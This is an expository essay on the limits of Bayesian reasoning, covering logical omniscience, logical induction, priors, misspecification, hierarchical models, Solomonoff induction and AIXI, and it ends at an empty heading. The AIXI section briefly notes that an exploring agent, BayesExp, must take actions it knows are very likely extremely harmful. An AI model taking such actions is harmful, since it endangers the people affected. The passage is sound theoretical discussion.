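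Adding probability to first-order logic makes it harder to determine which statements are valid. A statement is *valid* if it is true however the world might be, and a logic is *undecidable* if no computer procedure can determine, for every statement, whether it is valid. Ordinary first-order logic is already undecidable, but a computer that works through all possible proofs will eventually confirm any valid statement. Martín Abadi and Halpern proved in 1994 that no procedure can do this for first-order probability logic in general, so no set of axioms and rules that a computer could check is enough to prove all its valid statements. A single predicate such as "x is black" is enough to cause this problem when probabilities are assigned to possible worlds, and a single relation such as "x is the mother of y" is enough when they are assigned to things. Both logics become decidable if the number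 of things has a fixed upper limit.

A tug-of-war tournament has such a limit, which is one reason small worlds are manageable. Arithmetic and an open-ended list of things that might exist have no such limit. The theorem rules out a machine that can accept any collection of general beliefs and always determine whether they are coherent. It doesn't refute the ideal claim, because an ideal need not be something a machine could achieve.

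As with Davis's priests, a person can learn a general law only if her prior gives it some probability of its own. The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 how to assign probabilities to first-order statements. If everything has a name, the probability that every raven is black is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n ravens are all black. Suppose each raven is black with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The probability that all of them are black is then about 0.37 for 1,000 ravens, 0.00005 for 10,000, and zero for infinitely many.

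### Certain of every theorem

Mathematical statements cause a different problem. The axioms give probability 1 to anything that is true in every possible outcome, and a mathematical theorem is true in all of them. A coherent reasoner must therefore be certain of every theorem, including those nobody has proved. This assumption is called *logical omniscience*.

MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, gives the example of the digit in position 10¹⁰⁰ of the decimal expansion of π. The definition of π settles whether this digit is a 7, so a coherent reasoner must give that statement a probability of either 1 or 0. Anyone who hasn't computed the digit would sensibly say 0.1, or 0.2 after learning that the digit is odd. Mathematicians often reason this way. Before anyone proved the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, people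 had tried many maps and found none that needed a fifth. That was a good reason to become more confident in the theorem, but a logically omniscient reasoner would have been certain of it without checking any maps.

The logician Kurt Gödel thought that the probability of a mathematical statement could sometimes be estimated. His example was the claim that, for every n, at least one digit of π between positions n and n² is not zero. He thought this claim became more probable as people checked it for larger values of n. The philosopher George Boolos wondered how anyone would calculate the probability, and at what n it would pass 0.999.

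One possible repair is to treat a calculation like an unopened envelope. Rosa doesn't know what a computer will print when it reaches the digit, so she can spread her probability over ten possible printouts. But nine of them describe a computer that works perfectly and still prints the wrong digit, which is impossible. She has to include these impossible situations in her hypothesis space because she can't yet recognize them, and the usual arguments for coherence assumed that she could. MacFie therefore suggests working out afresh which rules suit this kind of uncertainty, which might not be the rules of probability.

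MacFie points out that the problem changes once computation is taken into account. For a single mathematical question, the best answer is the truth, and either a program that prints "1" or one that prints "0" gives it instantly. So it makes sense to judge only general methods, which must answer many questions within a time limit. MacFie recommends judging them by their average performance on the questions that come up in practice, because judging them by their worst performance doesn't work. If the penalty is the square of the error, answering 0.5 to everything guarantees a penalty of 0.25 each time, and no method can guarantee less unless it can solve the problem exactly.

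*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, replaces the requirement of coherence with a weaker one. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where a ticket for a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Each day, a theorem prover produces a few more results and the prices change. The Dutch book argument would require prices that no bookmaker could exploit, even one who knew all of mathematics. The paper requires only that no trader with an efficient (polynomial-time) strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money.

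Suppose the market keeps selling tickets on whether later and later digits of π are 7s, always at 5 cents. A trader who knows none of the digits can buy every ticket, win about one time in ten, and grow rich. To prevent this, the prices have to approach 10 cents, unless an efficient strategy can predict the digits better than that. The requirement therefore gives the sensible probability of 0.1 without assuming that anyone knows the digit.

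Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the requirement. Each day it considers a longer list of possible traders, combines their strategies while limiting how much each can lose, and searches for prices at which the combination makes almost no profit. They prove that the price of every provable statement approaches $1 and that the prices become coherent in the limit. The algorithm can also detect a pattern among theorems long before the prover reaches them. If an efficient program can generate a list of provable statements, the market eventually prices each new one near $1 as soon as it appears on the list.

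In exchange, the guarantees apply only in the long run. On any day the prices may be badly incoherent, and the proofs give no practical limit on how long a mistake will last. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, because it searches for its prices by brute force.

Logical induction keeps the Bayesian idea that good beliefs can't be exploited by others, and a defender of the ideal claim could call it a refinement of the same ideal. But its probabilities don't change by conditionalization on a fixed set of possibilities. A mathematician who calculates the digit, finds a 7 and raises her probability from 0.1 to 1 has reasoned well. The classical Bayesian ideal can't describe this as learning, because an ideal reasoner would have started at 1.

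## The prior: where the starting probabilities come from

Even with a complete and fixed list of hypotheses, a Bayesian reasoner needs a probability for each one before looking at any evidence. John took his prior from public-health figures, but those figures are evidence too, and the people who collected them had priors of their own. A prior can be the posterior from earlier evidence, but the chain of updates has to start with probabilities that rest on no evidence.

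### Dividing belief equally

The old *principle of indifference* gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on which quantity is treated evenly, and the principle provides no way to choose one. Easwaran, in *Bayesianism II*, gives the example of a cubical box whose sides are known only to be between 1 and 3 metres long. Spreading belief evenly over the possible lengths gives a probability of (2 − 1)/(3 − 1), or 1/2, that the sides are shorter than 2 metres. But each face has an area between 1 and 9 square metres, and spreading belief evenly over the areas gives a probability of (4 − 1)/(9 − 1), or 3/8, that a face is smaller than 4 square metres. A box with sides shorter than 2 metres is a box with faces smaller than 4 square metres, so the same statement has received two probabilities. Spreading belief evenly over the volumes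 gives a third, 7/26.

Equal starting probabilities can cause trouble even when the list of possibilities is finite. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap at first gave equal probability to every complete description of a set of things, and Norton explains why Carnap changed his mind. Three ravens, each either black or not, have eight complete descriptions, so each description gets a probability of 1/8. After two ravens turn out to be black, two descriptions remain, one in which the third raven is black and one in which it isn't, and they are still equally probable. The reasoner has learned nothing about the third raven from the first two, just as in Davis's example of the Brazilian babies.

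Carnap therefore shifted probability towards descriptions in which the things resemble one another. One way to do this is to be indifferent about the *number* of black ravens, giving 1/4 each to none, one, two and three. "All three are black" then has probability 1/4. "Only the third is not black" has 1/12, because it shares its quarter with two other descriptions. After two black ravens, the probability that the third is black is

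(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4

Each prior treats some set of possibilities equally, but only one lets the reasoner learn from examples. Carnap built in that learning when he chose the prior. As Norton points out, the probability axioms didn't justify it.

Norton argues that no probabilities can express complete ignorance about infinitely many possibilities. If a hydrogen atom will appear in one of infinitely many identical cubes of space, we can number the cubes in any order and sort them into four groups, with cubes 1, 5, 9 and so on in group A, cubes 2, 6, 10 and so on in group B, and the rest in C and D following the same pattern. The numbering was arbitrary, so swapping the numbers of two groups shouldn't change anyone's beliefs, and each group must have probability 1/4. But we can also pair all the cubes in A one to one with all the cubes in B, C and D, and swap those numbers. A must then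 be as probable as the other three groups combined, which contradicts each group having probability 1/4.

### Objective and subjective Bayesians

*Objective Bayesians* hold that there is one rational prior for anyone in a given situation. According to Easwaran, this view is common among Bayesians in physics and other sciences, who often rely on Cox's theorem and use the principle of indifference where they can. They need a reason to prefer one way of dividing the possibilities. Jaynes found one for a famous version of the box puzzle involving lines drawn at random across a circle, but admitted that other cases still needed a lot of work.

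The philosopher Jon Williamson defends a version of objective Bayesianism in which evidence limits the prior before indifference applies. Degrees of belief must obey the axioms of probability and fit what the person knows about frequencies and chances. Within those limits, they should be as even as possible. If John knows only that his disease affects between 2% and 10% of people like him, his degree of belief must lie between 0.02 and 0.10. He should adopt 0.10, the value in that range closest to an even split. This is much more sensible than the 1/2 that indifference alone would give him. But spreading belief evenly still requires a list of basic possibilities, so Williamson's view gives little help to someone who knows nothing about the box except its limits.

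*Subjective Bayesians*, who are more common in philosophy, allow many different priors. They accept that two reasonable people can have the same evidence and still disagree, even about whether it supports a hypothesis or counts against it. Suppose two detectives, Holt and Mills, both give the butler a probability of 0.2 of being the murderer. They also agree that the probability of muddy footprints is 0.5 if the butler did it, 0.9 if the gardener did and 0.1 if the cook did. Holt gives the gardener 0.7 and the cook 0.1, while Mills gives the gardener 0.1 and the cook 0.7. The police then find muddy footprints. Holt's overall probability of finding them was 0.74, so his probability for the butler falls to (0.2 × 0.5)/0.74, or about 0.14. Mills's overall probability was only 0.26, so his probability for the butler rises to about 0.38.

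Neither detective has made a mistake in updating. Norton observes that a complete prior already determines what a person will believe after any given piece of evidence, so no prior can be a neutral starting point. Someone who wants a particular conclusion can always find a coherent prior that leads to it, however much evidence there is.

### When shared evidence brings people together

Subjective Bayesians reply that the starting probabilities matter less as evidence accumulates. Suppose Ana and Ben know that a coin lands heads either 30% or 80% of the time. Ana gives the 30% hypothesis a probability of 0.01, and Ben gives it 0.99. They toss the coin 20 times and get 6 heads. This result is about 115,000 times as probable under the 30% hypothesis as under the 80% hypothesis. Ana's probability for the 30% hypothesis rises to 0.999 and Ben's to almost exactly 1, so the gap between them shrinks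 from 0.98 to less than 0.001.

*Convergence theorems* generalize this. If two people conditionalize on the same growing body of evidence, and neither gives probability zero to anything the other considers possible, their probabilities will eventually become as close as one likes. Easwaran notes that the exact results depend on how one measures closeness and what sequences of evidence one allows. The condition about zeros is essential. If Ana had ruled out 0.3, she would still be certain of 0.8 after a million tosses.

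The theorems also don't specify how long agreement will take. Easwaran's discussion of a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows how much can depend on the prior in the meantime. Suppose a jeweller has seen 100 emeralds, all green. "All emeralds are green" predicted this perfectly, but so did "the first 100 emeralds are green and all the others are blue". The ratio of their probabilities is therefore unchanged. If the jeweller is now 99% sure that the next emerald will be green, she must have given the second hypothesis a probability of at most 1% before seeing any emeralds. The next emerald will rule out at least one of the two hypotheses, but there is always another on which the change comes later.

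For people to converge on the truth, and not just agree with each other, the truth has to be among their hypotheses. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, state this condition and a second, that the data must be rich enough for some method to find the truth. Tossing one coin, for example, will never reveal the bias of a different coin. They think discussions of convergence usually make the first condition too easy to miss. In social science, they say, every model in use is false, and enough data would show it.

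### Almost certain and wrong

Suppose that Ana and Ben's coin is actually fair. This is *misspecification*, because both of their hypotheses are false. They toss it 100 times and get 50 heads. The probability of a particular sequence with 50 heads is 0.3⁵⁰ × 0.7⁵⁰, or 0.21⁵⁰, if the bias is 0.3. If the bias is 0.8, it is 0.8⁵⁰ × 0.2⁵⁰, or 0.16⁵⁰. Someone who began with equal priors now has odds of

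(0.21 / 0.16)⁵⁰ ≈ 803,000 to 1

in favour of 0.3. That person is almost certain that the coin favours tails, and expects only 30 heads in the next 100 tosses.

Ana and Ben also agree. Ana began with odds of 99 to 1 against 0.3 and now has odds of about 8,000 to 1 in its favour. Convergence of opinion was supposed to make priors harmless, but they have converged on a falsehood. More data would make them more confident in it. After 200 tosses with 100 heads, someone who started with equal priors would have odds of about 650 billion to 1 in favour of 0.3.

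A quantity called the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* explains why 0.3 wins. It measures how far a hypothesis is from the true process, by taking the logarithm of how much more probable the true process makes each outcome and averaging over the outcomes that actually occur. For a fair coin, the divergence of a hypothesis with bias b is

½ log(0.5 / b) + ½ log(0.5 / (1 − b))

Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.087 for 0.3 and 0.223 for 0.8. The difference is about 0.136 per toss, so after 100 tosses the odds in favour of 0.3 have grown by a factor of about e^13.6, the same 803,000 as before. Gelman and Shalizi explain that, under fairly mild conditions, belief settles on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. Those hypotheses may still be far from the truth in the respects that matter to the person using them.

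Beliefs may also never settle. Suppose the two hypotheses are that a coin's probability of heads is 0.3 or 0.7, and the coin is actually fair, so both are equally far from the truth. If they start out equally likely, the odds in favour of 0.7 are 7/3 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. A lead of ten heads favours 0.7 by about 4,800 to 1, and a lead of ten tails favours 0.3 by the same amount. A fair coin tossed forever will produce both leads again and again, so the reasoner will keep switching between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

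Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that such failures can occur even when the hypothesis space contains a good approximation to the truth. They simulated a standard statistical problem, predicting one quantity from up to 50 or 100 others, of which only four mattered. The Bayesian learner could use any number of the available predictors, and assumed that the random noise was equally large everywhere. In the simulated data, however, about half the points were exactly zero on every variable, with no noise, and the rest were twice as noisy as the learner's best hypothesis implied.

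These noiseless points lie exactly where the correct prediction would put them, and the hypothesis space contained a hypothesis with the correct average predictions and the correct overall amount of noise. Even so, the learner shifted its belief towards hypotheses that used far too many variables. It predicted badly and was overconfident about its accuracy. When the noise really was equal everywhere, the same method worked very well, and allowing it more variables did no harm.

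Roughly, the learner went wrong because a mixture of hypotheses can predict different amounts of noise at different points, which no single hypothesis can do. Complicated hypotheses can make the same predictions at the noiseless points and different predictions elsewhere, so their mixture predicts little noise at the noiseless points and a lot at the others. This makes the data more probable, even though the mixture's average predictions are worse than those of the simple hypothesis.

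The learner eventually recovered with 50 variables and took much longer with 100. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with infinitely many variables, but their simulations can't prove that. An earlier paper by Grünwald and John Langford proved a failure of this kind for a more artificial problem. Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen" and say it is not yet known how often real data behave this way.

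Their remedy is to make the learner trust the data less. The posterior becomes proportional to

prior × likelihood^η

where η, the *learning rate*, is 1 for ordinary Bayesian updating and 0 for someone who never learns. Their method chooses η from the data, and in one example it chose about 0.4. This restored good predictions, whereas choosing η by a standard Bayesian method did not. The remedy requires a good hypothesis to be present. With the fair coin, an η of 0.5 would only reduce the odds for 0.3 from 803,000 to about 900, and they would keep growing. Bruinsma, Foong and Turner, in *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?*, add that changing the rule also gives up the arguments that were supposed to justify Bayesian updating.

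### Who notices that the model is wrong?

The 100 tosses clearly fit even a bias of 0.3 badly. With that bias, the chance of getting 50 or more heads would be only about 1 in 45,000. The posterior doesn't show this because it only measures how probable 0.3 is relative to 0.8, so 0.3 can come out far ahead whether it fits the tosses well or just less badly than 0.8.

Gelman and Shalizi conclude that an essential part of good statistics lies outside Bayesian updating. After fitting a model, they use it to simulate new data and check whether the simulations resemble the real data. If not, they look for the reason and build a different model. In a study of American voters, for example, they first assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs showed that this didn't fit. When they let the effect vary, they found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states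 such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. Updating helped them fit each model, but they never calculated the probability that either was true.

A Bayesian can reply that the original hypothesis space was too small. If it had included a model in which the effect of income varied, ordinary updating would have favoured that model. Gelman and Shalizi often enlarge their own models in this way, but they deny that anyone could include every possibility from the start, because a prior that covered every model compatible with what they know would be impossible to work with or interpret. They also point out that scientists can tell a theory has problems before they have a replacement. By 1900, physicists knew of several results that Newtonian physics couldn't explain, but they didn't yet have relativity or quantum mechanics to compare it with.

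*Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian* (Kruschke, 2013) defends the larger-model reply with an example. Kruschke fitted a straight line to 50 points that seemed to curve slightly upwards. A numerical check for curvature was inconclusive, because simulations from the straight-line model produced at least as much apparent curvature about 12% of the time. Kruschke then added a curvature term to the model, and noise that allows occasional extreme values, and updated again. The curvature term was clearly above zero, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26. That result was correct, because Kruschke had generated the points from a curve.

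So once someone has thought of a curve, Bayesian updating can test it better than a check that names no alternative. But the straight-line model gave curves zero probability, so updating within it couldn't have suggested one. Kruschke thinks noticing the curve may itself be Bayesian, because the mind may have a vast library of patterns, each with a prior, and see whichever is most probable given the data. If that is right, a statistician who checks a model is using a larger Bayesian model to criticize a smaller one. The library could still lack the pattern that matters, leaving the statistician in the same position as Ana and Ben.

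In *Rejoinder to discussion of 'Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics'* (2013), Gelman and Shalizi conceded that Kruschke was "perhaps correct" that the comparison could be Bayesian. They asked how an AI system could do the whole job. It could fit models and might assemble new ones from standard parts, but they couldn't see how it would judge whether simulated data looked wrong without a "homunculus", a little person inside to look at the graphs. Programs such as RefineStat now automate part of this work, but the way they rewrite failed models isn't conditionalization, so it gives little support to the mechanism claim.

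### Learning a prior from experience

Some priors can be learned. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, explain how with an example from Goodman. Someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that some contain only black marbles and the others only white. If she then draws one black marble from a new bag, she can be fairly sure that the rest of that bag is black too, even though one marble would normally be weak evidence about a whole bag. She has learned that each bag contains marbles of a single colour. This is an *overhypothesis*, a general belief that determines which specific hypotheses are plausible.

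A *hierarchical Bayesian model* represents this by having priors at several levels. At the lowest level are hypotheses about the proportion of black marbles in each bag. Above them are hypotheses about two numbers that describe bags in general: β, the average proportion of black marbles, and α, which is small if each bag tends to have a single colour and large if all the bags are similar mixtures. After one black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next is black is

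(αβ + 1) / (α + 1)

If β is 0.5, the probability that a bag's second marble is black after the first was black is about 0.95 when α is 0.1 but only about 0.55 when α is 10. An ordinary Bayesian model fixes α and β in advance. The hierarchical model has a prior over them and updates it with every marble from every bag, so experience with old bags changes what it predicts about new ones. After seeing 20 bags, each all black or all white, and one black marble from a new bag, it expected the new bag to be about 99% black. The same model with α and β fixed gave 75%, however many bags it had seen.

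People seem to make this kind of inference. In an earlier study, participants imagined meeting one brown-skinned, obese member of an unfamiliar tribe on a Pacific island. They concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin but not that most were obese, and explained that skin colour varies little within a tribe while weight varies a lot. The hierarchical model made similar inferences after it was given data on 20 other tribes.

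The model also helps explain how young children learn that objects with the same name usually have the same shape. In an experiment by the psychologist Linda Smith and colleagues, 17-month-olds spent eight weeks playing with two examples from each of four made-up categories. The two examples shared a name and a shape but differed in colour, texture and size. When the children later saw an object from a new category, they chose another object of the same shape as its match 70% of the time. The hierarchical model learned the same preference from the same eight objects. It also predicts that a learner given a fixed number of examples will learn the general rule best from two examples in each of many categories. A learner who sees only one example per category can't tell whether a category's members are alike, and one who sees many examples from a few categories learns little about categories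 in general.

Another group of children saw the same pairs of objects without names, and didn't extend the rule to new categories. But the model predicts that they would, as long as they understood that each pair belonged together. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the children may not have understood this, but also think that the model may need to give names a special role.

Hierarchical models show how a person could learn the different priors that Davis's priests and babies require, without a theorist choosing them. But she also needs to group priests with other occupations rather than with babies. An extended version of the model learns some groupings by itself. Given two examples from each of four categories, it separated categories of solid objects, whose members share a shape, from categories of substances, whose members share a material.

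The top level of the model still has to be assumed. The marble model needs a prior over α and β, although changing that prior barely affects the results. Its designers also chose the mathematical form of the hypotheses and the features it records, and they assumed that it could recognize a new shape *as* a shape. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that some overhypotheses must be innate. They hope that adding levels will eventually lead to knowledge so simple or general that it could plausibly be innate. A theory of the mind could reasonably stop there, but a simple assumption at the top can be false, and no amount of learning at the levels below would correct it.

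### Why a rough prior is enough for some tasks

On a narrow task, a prior can often be wrong without doing much harm. If a film has earned $40 million so far, someone who thought the exponent for film earnings was 1.5 instead of 1.7 would predict a total of about $63 million instead of $60 million. A researcher who has to fit the prior to people's behaviour also knows what kind of quantity it describes, and can compare the fitted prior with records of that quantity.

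The prior matters much more when someone has to choose between theories. Suppose a trial measures a drug's effect as 3 points, with a standard error (the typical size of the measurement's error) of 1 point. One hypothesis is that the drug does nothing, the other is that it has some effect, and the two have equal prior probabilities. If the second hypothesis spreads its probability evenly over effects from −10 to 10, the odds are about 11 to 1 that the drug has an effect. If the range is −1,000 to 1,000 instead, the odds are about 9 to 1 that the drug does nothing, because most of the second hypothesis's probability has gone to enormous effects that the trial has ruled out. Yet anyone who assumes that the drug has an effect will estimate it as about 3 points with either range.

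This sensitivity is one reason Gelman and Shalizi distrust calculated probabilities for whole models. Bruinsma and colleagues give a related warning, citing the statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, who showed that in problems with many unknowns "arbitrary details of the prior really matter". They also cite experiments on large neural networks in which the exact Bayesian posterior predicts worse than altered versions of it, partly, it seems, because of the usual choice of prior.

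A mind that can think about anything has all of these difficulties. It has to choose between theories, often with little evidence about each, and it has many more unknowns than a coin or a film does. Its hypothesis space is also much more likely to leave out the truth. Bruinsma and colleagues recommend using Bayesian calculation to work out what a set of assumptions implies, then revising the assumptions if the results look wrong. This is good advice for a statistician, who can draw on knowledge outside the model. But if one system of updating is supposed to be the whole mind, nothing outside it can revise its assumptions, so its prior has to be good enough from the start for every subject it will have to handle. Solomonoff induction is an attempt to specify such a prior.

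## Solomonoff induction and AIXI: a fully specified Bayesian intelligence

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed that a reasoner should treat every program a computer can run as a hypothesis, and that each extra bit of length should halve a program's prior probability. Marcus Hutter later added actions and rewards, which turned Solomonoff's predictor into an agent called AIXI. Nobody can build AIXI, but its mathematics specifies a single Bayesian system meant to handle any task.

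### Every program is a hypothesis

In Solomonoff induction, a reasoner receives all its observations as a string of 0s and 1s and tries to predict the next symbol. Each hypothesis is a program that prints such a string. The programs run on a *universal Turing machine*, an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can imitate any other computer.

To see where the weights come from, imagine feeding the machine random coin tosses instead of a program. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular 10-bit program is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) reaches the same weights from the principle of indifference. Of all the possible 20-bit inputs, 1,024 begin with any given 10-bit program, but only 32 begin with any given 15-bit one. Treating all long inputs equally therefore favours short programs. The prior probability of a string x is

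M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over every program p whose output begins with x

The sum leaves out programs that merely add unused bits to a shorter one, which keeps the total from exceeding 1. To predict, the reasoner divides one such sum by another:

M(next symbol is 1 | x) = M(x followed by 1) / M(x)

This is ordinary conditionalization: programs that printed something else drop out.

The jeweller with 100 green emeralds is a simple example, with 1 standing for green and 0 for blue. Program A is 10 bits long and prints 1 forever. Program B prints 1 a hundred times and then 0 forever, and is 20 bits long because it must specify when to switch. If these were the only two programs, the odds would start at 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1 in favour of A. As before, the 100 green emeralds leave the odds unchanged. The probability that the next emerald is green is then 1,024/1,025, or about 0.999. If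 it is blue, A is ruled out and B has probability 1.

In Goodman's puzzle, nothing explained why the jeweller should start out favouring "all emeralds are green". Here the lengths of the programs determine the prior. They would also determine the prior probability that Rosa couldn't get from reverse Bayesianism when her neighbour mentioned rats, because any hypothesis that a program can express already has one.

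The full calculation includes a program for every possible switching point, and some numbers take fewer bits to describe than others. Solomonoff's reasoner would therefore assign a slightly higher probability to a blue emerald after 1,000,000 green ones than after 982,093. Both probabilities are tiny, and the *Treatise* says it makes some sense to be cautious about simple numbers.

### A limit on the number of mistakes

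A reasoner that uses Solomonoff's prior and always guesses the more probable symbol makes a limited number of mistakes on any sequence that a program can print. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest such program, called the sequence's *Kolmogorov complexity*. Whenever a guess is wrong, the programs that predicted the actual symbol had at most half of the remaining weight, so at least half of it disappears. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^(−K), because the shortest program that prints the sequence is never eliminated. The weight can therefore halve at most K times, so the reasoner makes at most K mistakes, however long the sequence is. For example, if a 1,000-bit program generates everything the reasoner sees, the reasoner makes at most 1,000 mistakes.

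Solomonoff proved a similar result in 1978 for sequences that involve chance. At each step, take the difference between the predicted probability and the true one, and square it. Then

expected total of the squared errors < K(μ) × ln 2 + a constant

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. Infinitely many errors can have a finite total only if they shrink towards zero. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result that justifies using the method for long sequences of low complexity.

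The bound limits the total number of mistakes but not when they occur, and a sequence can follow a simple pattern for years and then change. The bound can also be far too high. The *Treatise* gives the example of a sequence that repeats one detailed image, which takes about a million bits to describe. The bound allows about a million mistakes, but the reasoner should make very few after seeing the complete image once, because the instruction to repeat it is a short program.

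The guarantee assumes only that some program can compute the true probabilities. This is much weaker than assuming that one of two hypotheses about a coin is true, and it makes misspecification seem almost impossible. Even when the assumption is false, Solomonoff's method predicts nearly as well as any computable method.

### Adding actions and rewards

AIXI takes an action on each turn and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs that read its actions and output the observations and rewards it will receive. AIXI discards the programs whose output doesn't match what it has received so far. It then calculates the future reward of every possible plan under each remaining program, averages each plan's rewards using the programs' weights, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest average.

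Planning matters because taking the largest immediate reward can mean missing a larger one later. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) describes a game in which an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down on the next turn for sixteen times the reward that resting would give on that turn. An agent that looks only one turn ahead will always rest.

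Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to turn their definition of intelligence into a number. Let V(π, μ) be the total reward, between 0 and 1, that an agent π can expect in an environment μ. The agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) over every computable environment μ

Suppose there were only two environments: a choice between levers, which takes 5 bits to describe, and chess, which takes 15. (A real description of chess would be much longer.) An agent that earns 0.6 with the levers and nothing at chess scores 0.6/32, or about 0.019. An agent that plays chess perfectly but earns nothing with the levers scores 1/32,768, or about 0.00003. Because simpler environments count for more, Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic learner that only records which actions have earned rewards. AIXI has the highest possible score because it chooses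 its actions to maximize this sum.

Legg and Hutter defend the weights with an intelligence-test question about which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58. People choose 10 because they prefer the simpler rule, a preference known as *Occam's razor*. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Test writers' preference for simple rules doesn't show that simple environments deserve exponentially more weight in a measure of intelligence.

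### A different machine gives a different prior

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI to goals other than reward, describes the original agent as "a clean and nearly parameter-free description of general intelligence". The most troublesome remaining choice is which machine runs the programs.

If the jeweller's machine has a built-in instruction for "green a hundred times, then blue", program B might now take 10 bits and program A 20. After 100 green emeralds, the probability that the next is green would be 1/1,025. For any string, however complicated, someone could design a universal machine that prints it from a one-bit program.

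The usual reply is that the choice of machine matters less as evidence accumulates. Any universal machine can run another's programs if it has an interpreter, which is itself a program. If the interpreter is 300 bits long, switching machines adds at most 300 bits to the length of any hypothesis, and so at most 300 to the limit on mistakes. Over an endless sequence, 300 extra mistakes are negligible, but they could include every prediction a jeweller makes in her life. The *Treatise* suggests giving the reasoner existing scientific knowledge at the start, so that it never has too little evidence. It also suggests calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine, but admits that nobody has agreed on one.

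AIXI has a worse problem, because its prior affects what evidence it gets. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how to build a universal machine that makes AIXI follow almost any policy forever. Suppose AIXI can pull one of two levers. It has learned that the left one gives a reward of 0.2 every turn, and it has never tried the right one, which would give 1. One hypothesis is that the world is ordinary until someone pulls the right lever, after which every reward is zero forever. The paper's construction can give this hypothesis ten times the weight of all the ordinary ones combined.

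Pulling the left lever never changes those odds, because the hypothesis and the ordinary ones make the same predictions about it. The right lever has at most a 1 in 11 chance of being worthwhile, so its expected reward is at most 1/11, or about 0.09 per turn. The left lever gives a reward of 0.2, so AIXI keeps pulling it and never discovers its mistake.

Every step of this reasoning is correct by Bayesian standards. Ana and Ben's disagreement about their coin shrank because they both saw the same tosses, whatever they believed. But AIXI expects the right lever to be bad, so it never makes the one observation that would correct that belief. Leike and Hutter call this kind of prior *dogmatic*. With another prior, AIXI correctly predicts only a third of the symbols in a binary sequence, which is worse than random guessing.

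The same construction undermines the measure of intelligence. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which that policy scores almost as high as possible. Leike and Hutter also show that AIXI scores poorly on some machines.

Requiring a short interpreter would not reliably exclude such machines, even though they look contrived. With odds of ten to one, the bad machine needs only 4 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. An interpreter that lets the ordinary machine run the bad machine's programs has to describe the policy, but a policy like "always pull left" takes few bits to describe.

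The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions one method, *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true. A dogmatic AIXI would then eventually try the right lever. But an agent that explores may also enter a trap it can't escape. Leike and Hutter note that one such agent, BayesExp, has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent that explores in this way also no longer always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It still updates as a Bayesian, but its success also depends on how it explores.

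### No computer can run it

*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains that Solomonoff's prior is incomputable because calculating it requires running every program, and some programs never stop. A program that has printed nothing for a year may be about to print the string x, or it may run silently forever, and no general method can determine which. A computer can estimate M(x), the prior probability of x, by adding the weight of each program it finds that prints x. The estimate rises towards the true value, but there is no way to know how much is still missing. Predictions are harder still, because they are ratios of two such estimates and can move in either direction. An intractable problem, by contrast, could be solved by a computer with enough time.

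Incomputability also means that AIXI's hypothesis space excludes any world that contains AIXI or another agent like it. The space contains every computable environment, but no program can compute what AIXI will do. The space is therefore still misspecified for such worlds.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him. AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can change how it chooses its actions. A real machine has parts that can overheat or be unplugged, and it would presumably need to account for this.

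The most direct repair is to have the agent predict its own actions as part of the sequence, instead of treating them as outside input. Wyeth and Hutter tested this idea in one of the simplest environments possible, where the reward is always a copy of the agent's last action. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the modified agent's predictions never settle on this rule, which a person would notice almost at once.

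The proof assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself. Rescaling the predicted probabilities to add up to 1 also solves the problem for environments without chance. Wyeth and Hutter are more enthusiastic about *reflective AIXI*, which adds to the hypothesis space machines that can consult an oracle about machines of their own kind. The agent then belongs to its own hypothesis space. But reflective AIXI still needs unlimited computation, so it can't show how an agent with a finite brain should think about itself.

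### Is simulating every universe a kind of thinking?

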